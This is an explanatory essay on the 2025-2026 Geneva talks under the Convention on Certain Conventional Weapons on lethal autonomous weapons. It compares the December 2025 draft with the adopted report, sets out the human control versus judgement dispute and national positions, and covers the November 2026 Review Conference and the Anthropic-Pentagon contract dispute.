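An officer who launches a loitering munition works within limits set by her own government. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether an international rule should set some of those limits. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

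In 2023 the members gave a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) until 2026 to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it repeatedly as delegations objected.

### The draft of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version dated 18 December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "functionally integrated" weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if an operator set the target profile beforehand, or if an army uses it only to destroy objects. The munition that searches farmland for a rocket launcher therefore falls within the definition.

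According to the draft, keeping such weapons within international law requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists five measures states should take to secure this. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the munition.

| Measure in the draft | Effect on the loitering munition |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics | Somebody has to judge the search lawful |
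| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | For example, one type of vehicle, half an hour, ten square kilometres and one strike |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself | The munition may not follow a launcher into the next district |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | If nobody can recall the munition, it must disable or destroy itself |
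| A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | A launcher qualifies, but a farm building does not |

The draft contains no figures, so each government would decide how large an area is too large. Governments could also disagree about when "context-appropriate" requires a person to be involved. Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament programme that follows the talks. Its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, in advance. Most of the five measures work in advance, which suggests that the draft allowed indirect control.

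Under two short clauses in the draft, states should take measures to prevent and reduce, "as much as possible", unintended bias, including bias in data sets, and automation bias. Neither clause includes a test, so an army that gave its operators a short lecture on automation bias could claim to have complied. The draft covers only weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention, so the automation bias clause would protect only against misplaced trust by the people who launch or supervise them. It would not obviously apply to an officer approving names from Lavender, although deference to the machine is a more obvious danger there.

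### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, examines the new definition. The components no longer have to be functionally integrated, only "operating together", and the system must be "capable of" an attack that results in loss of life without its operator intervening.

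Sari explains that the old wording covered a component only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not covered, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could send data to one. Some targeting software might then need the legal review that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The chair maintained that the two wordings mean the same thing. Sari doubts this and thinks it is unclear whether governments intended such a wide definition.

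According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair said a few hours before the adoption that he read the definition as depending on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. Anduril's Altius drone would therefore seem to fall under the definition even when an operator makes the final decision on each target.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" in the definition means a group the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the weapon counts as autonomous. The drone swarm described earlier, which a brigade sent against one formation of tanks, would apparently fall outside the definition while it attacked that formation. The chair's reading leaves unclear whether it would still do so once the tanks scattered.

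Most of the other changes were cuts.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", as delegates cited it |
| Law that the human role must secure | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Cut |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions into account | References cut |
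| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Cut |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Cut |
| Changes by a system to its own mission | Require human intervention | Missing, according to France |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Consensus can remove a provision that most delegations would accept, as happened with the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the adoption, the chair explains why he deleted it. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but replacing it with "should" risked weakening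 obligations that states already had. He left the matter to possible future negotiations, and Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

The final text also omits a requirement from earlier 2026 drafts that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The requirement would have given engineers something to test and investigators something to ask for after a wrongful strike. The draft of 3 September still contained the safeguards against bias, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the final cuts.

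A smaller change affects the disputed phrase. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch, urged governments to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Türkiye and the United States cited the agreed phrase as "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". Software can in a sense control a weapon, so a lawyer could argue that the phrase doesn't require control to be human. Türkiye also stated its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control.

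A week later, delegations disagreed about the result at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair called it "a monumental result". Austria said it was "quite below our expectations", citing the deletion of important paragraphs and late changes from a few delegations. Both views had merit, because governments had never before agreed on what these weapons are, yet the agreed text binds nobody and is in several respects weaker than the draft from nine months earlier.

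### Control or judgement

The United States has objected to the word "control" for years. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports that over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the group's session in March 2026. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

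The difference between judgement and control matters for an officer whose munition will search a field for half an hour. She exercises judgement when she studies the traffic, sets the limits and decides to launch, but she has very little control afterwards. If the rule requires judgement, investigators would look mainly at her decision to launch. A rule requiring control would also let them ask what she had arranged in case a school bus arrived. The phrase "good faith" seems to make the American wording even more forgiving, because an officer can honestly believe a bad estimate of the false-match rate. However, the word "care" might require her to have checked the estimate.

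American officials have reasons for this preference besides wanting freedom to act. They argue that commanders and operators are accountable for a lethal decision, and that too much attention to technical control over a machine can obscure this. They also fear that a rigid standard would slow their forces against enemies who accept no such limits. The Lieber Institute's article describes an American destroyer in the Red Sea whose operator faces fast-moving threats, and suggests that a rigid requirement could force operators to control everything by hand.

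The December draft largely avoided that problem because it allowed people to exercise much of their control before launch. Italy said the adopted text recognised that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". The United States itself praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement after the group adopted them.

Governments also disagree about whether one threshold can suit every weapon. The United States says that "appropriate" deliberately has no fixed meaning, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A defence against incoming drones, for example, may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city. The right amount plainly does vary, as the term "context-appropriate" already implied, but governments still disagree about whether there should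 also be a minimum that no context can lower.

In their article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani suggest adding minimum review procedures, and stricter requirements for high-risk functions, to the American standard. They cite the reported 20-second checks in Gaza as evidence that flexible judgement can become a formality when targets come quickly. The minimums could be different for a ship's defences than for use in a city, which would address much of the American objection to a single threshold.

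### Existing law or new law

Russia opposes new rules more flatly. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He agreed that human control is important for complying with IHL, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also said that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the harm that IHL exists to prevent. This is close to Arkin's argument and has the same weakness, since nobody has published a fair comparison of soldiers and machines.

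The United States likewise holds that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. Both governments are right that the law has no gap in the simplest sense, because it already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and an officer who launches one recklessly can be guilty of a crime.

Governments that want a treaty reply that those laws were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Seven states led this group at the Review Conference in November: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In September, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" that could undermine international law, and said technology was moving too fast for more discussion without a clear aim. Panama objected that the agreed text left out practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

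The case for a new rule is strongest on timing and scale, because IHL lets armies stretch what counts as a single "attack", as Article 36 feared. A new rule would prevent this only if it set specific limits, and governments have not yet agreed on any.

China's position is harder to place. Its delegates say that autonomous weapons must always remain under human control, and China supports a binding instrument, but only "when conditions are ripe". Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) describes a Chinese working paper from 2022 that would ban a weapon only if it had all five of these characteristics:

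1. It is lethal.
2. It is fully autonomous, so that nobody can intervene.
3. Nobody can terminate its operation.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves in ways that people do not control.

States would ban only weapons that met all five conditions. If a weapon lacked any one of them, states would regulate it by requiring "appropriate" human involvement. Adding a working off switch would therefore exempt a weapon from the ban, even if it was bad at distinguishing civilians from fighters. The ban would also add little to existing law, because any weapon that met all five conditions would already be unlawful as indiscriminate.

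Chinese delegates present this as a balance between humanitarian principles and legitimate security needs. Mako thinks it mainly protects China's freedom to develop supervised autonomous weapons. The two explanations are compatible. India gives a similar reason for caution, saying that states face different security realities and that rules should not stigmatise a technology or hold back legitimate research.

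The voting record shows the same divisions. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, considered a resolution urging governments to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution received 156 votes in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

### Whether people may be targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and assists victims of war, supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. It explains both in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One addition would ban autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, or which people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact.

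The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects these weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, which under human rights law may use force only as a last resort. The adopted text does not cover policing, since it now refers only to the law of armed conflict.

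The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon reaches it. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object in that time. The ICRC says that earlier drafts included this restriction and that removing it seriously weakened the text. It appears to be referring to the December clause on "military objects".

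A ban based on target profiles is blunt, because it would allow a weapon that recognises tanks and kills their crews but forbid one that recognises soldiers in a trench far from any civilian. Those soldiers are lawful targets, so an army would give up some attacks that the law now permits. The ban does cover the targets that are harder for a machine to classify correctly, since a person's legal status can change in a second and a tank's seldom does. However, a tank crew can also surrender, and the ICRC's rule would not help a machine detect the surrender.

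The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch want a ban on anti-personnel systems as well, though Human Rights Watch was willing to leave that ban for later negotiations. American policy already treats weapons that target people somewhat differently, since Directive 3000.09 exempts defensive systems only if they target objects. But officials may still approve an autonomous weapon that targets people.

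### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members of the CCW met in Geneva for five days in November to decide what to do with the agreed text. Support for negotiations had grown. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 supporting states in August, 66 of them members of the convention. By early September the count was 76, including 70 members, which was already a majority of the convention's membership. Halfway through the conference the campaign counted 98 states, but this figure also includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

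A majority was not enough to secure legal rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. On Saturday 21 November, the members settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

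Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

Thöni's description is fair in one respect, because the earlier mandate was only for "elements" and the new one is for an instrument. But governments must reach consensus both on the text and on its legal force. A government that opposes binding rules can work on the text for two years, weaken it as others make concessions, and still refuse to make it a protocol.

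Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting ban. South Africa wants a clear negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention includes states with very different military capabilities. A treaty among supporters alone could be much stricter, but it might not bind the countries most likely to build these weapons.

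### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Without an international rule, national policy largely determines what an officer may do. The United States set its standard in 2012 with Directive 3000.09 and updated it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, a legal review, and technology that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. In a commentary published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre concluded from the directive's limits on time and area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that operate for an unlimited time or over an unlimited area.

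On these points the directive is stricter than the text adopted in Geneva, which no longer refers to explainability, so the content of the rules can't fully explain American resistance to a treaty. The government also seems to want to keep the power to interpret and change them, and the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without asking another country or Congress.

Companies that supply the military with AI can try to set their own limits on its use. Anthropic, whose model Claude runs inside Maven, clashed with the Pentagon over such limits in 2026. According to the Lieber Institute article from May, the company had red lines on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the Pentagon resisted writing such restrictions into the contract and insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that referred to existing policy requirements for human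 control.

The Pentagon's condition resembles the American position in Geneva, where the government also argues that existing law is restrictive enough. Anthropic's restriction would have gone further, because the directive allows senior officials to approve a fully autonomous weapon. People can reasonably object to letting a company decide this, since voters did not choose its managers and another supplier may accept terms it refuses. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a contract is one of the few ways it can act on that knowledge.

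A proposal in the US Senate would write the American standard into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it without Congress. Unless the law defined "appropriate", officers would have as much latitude under it as they have under the directive.
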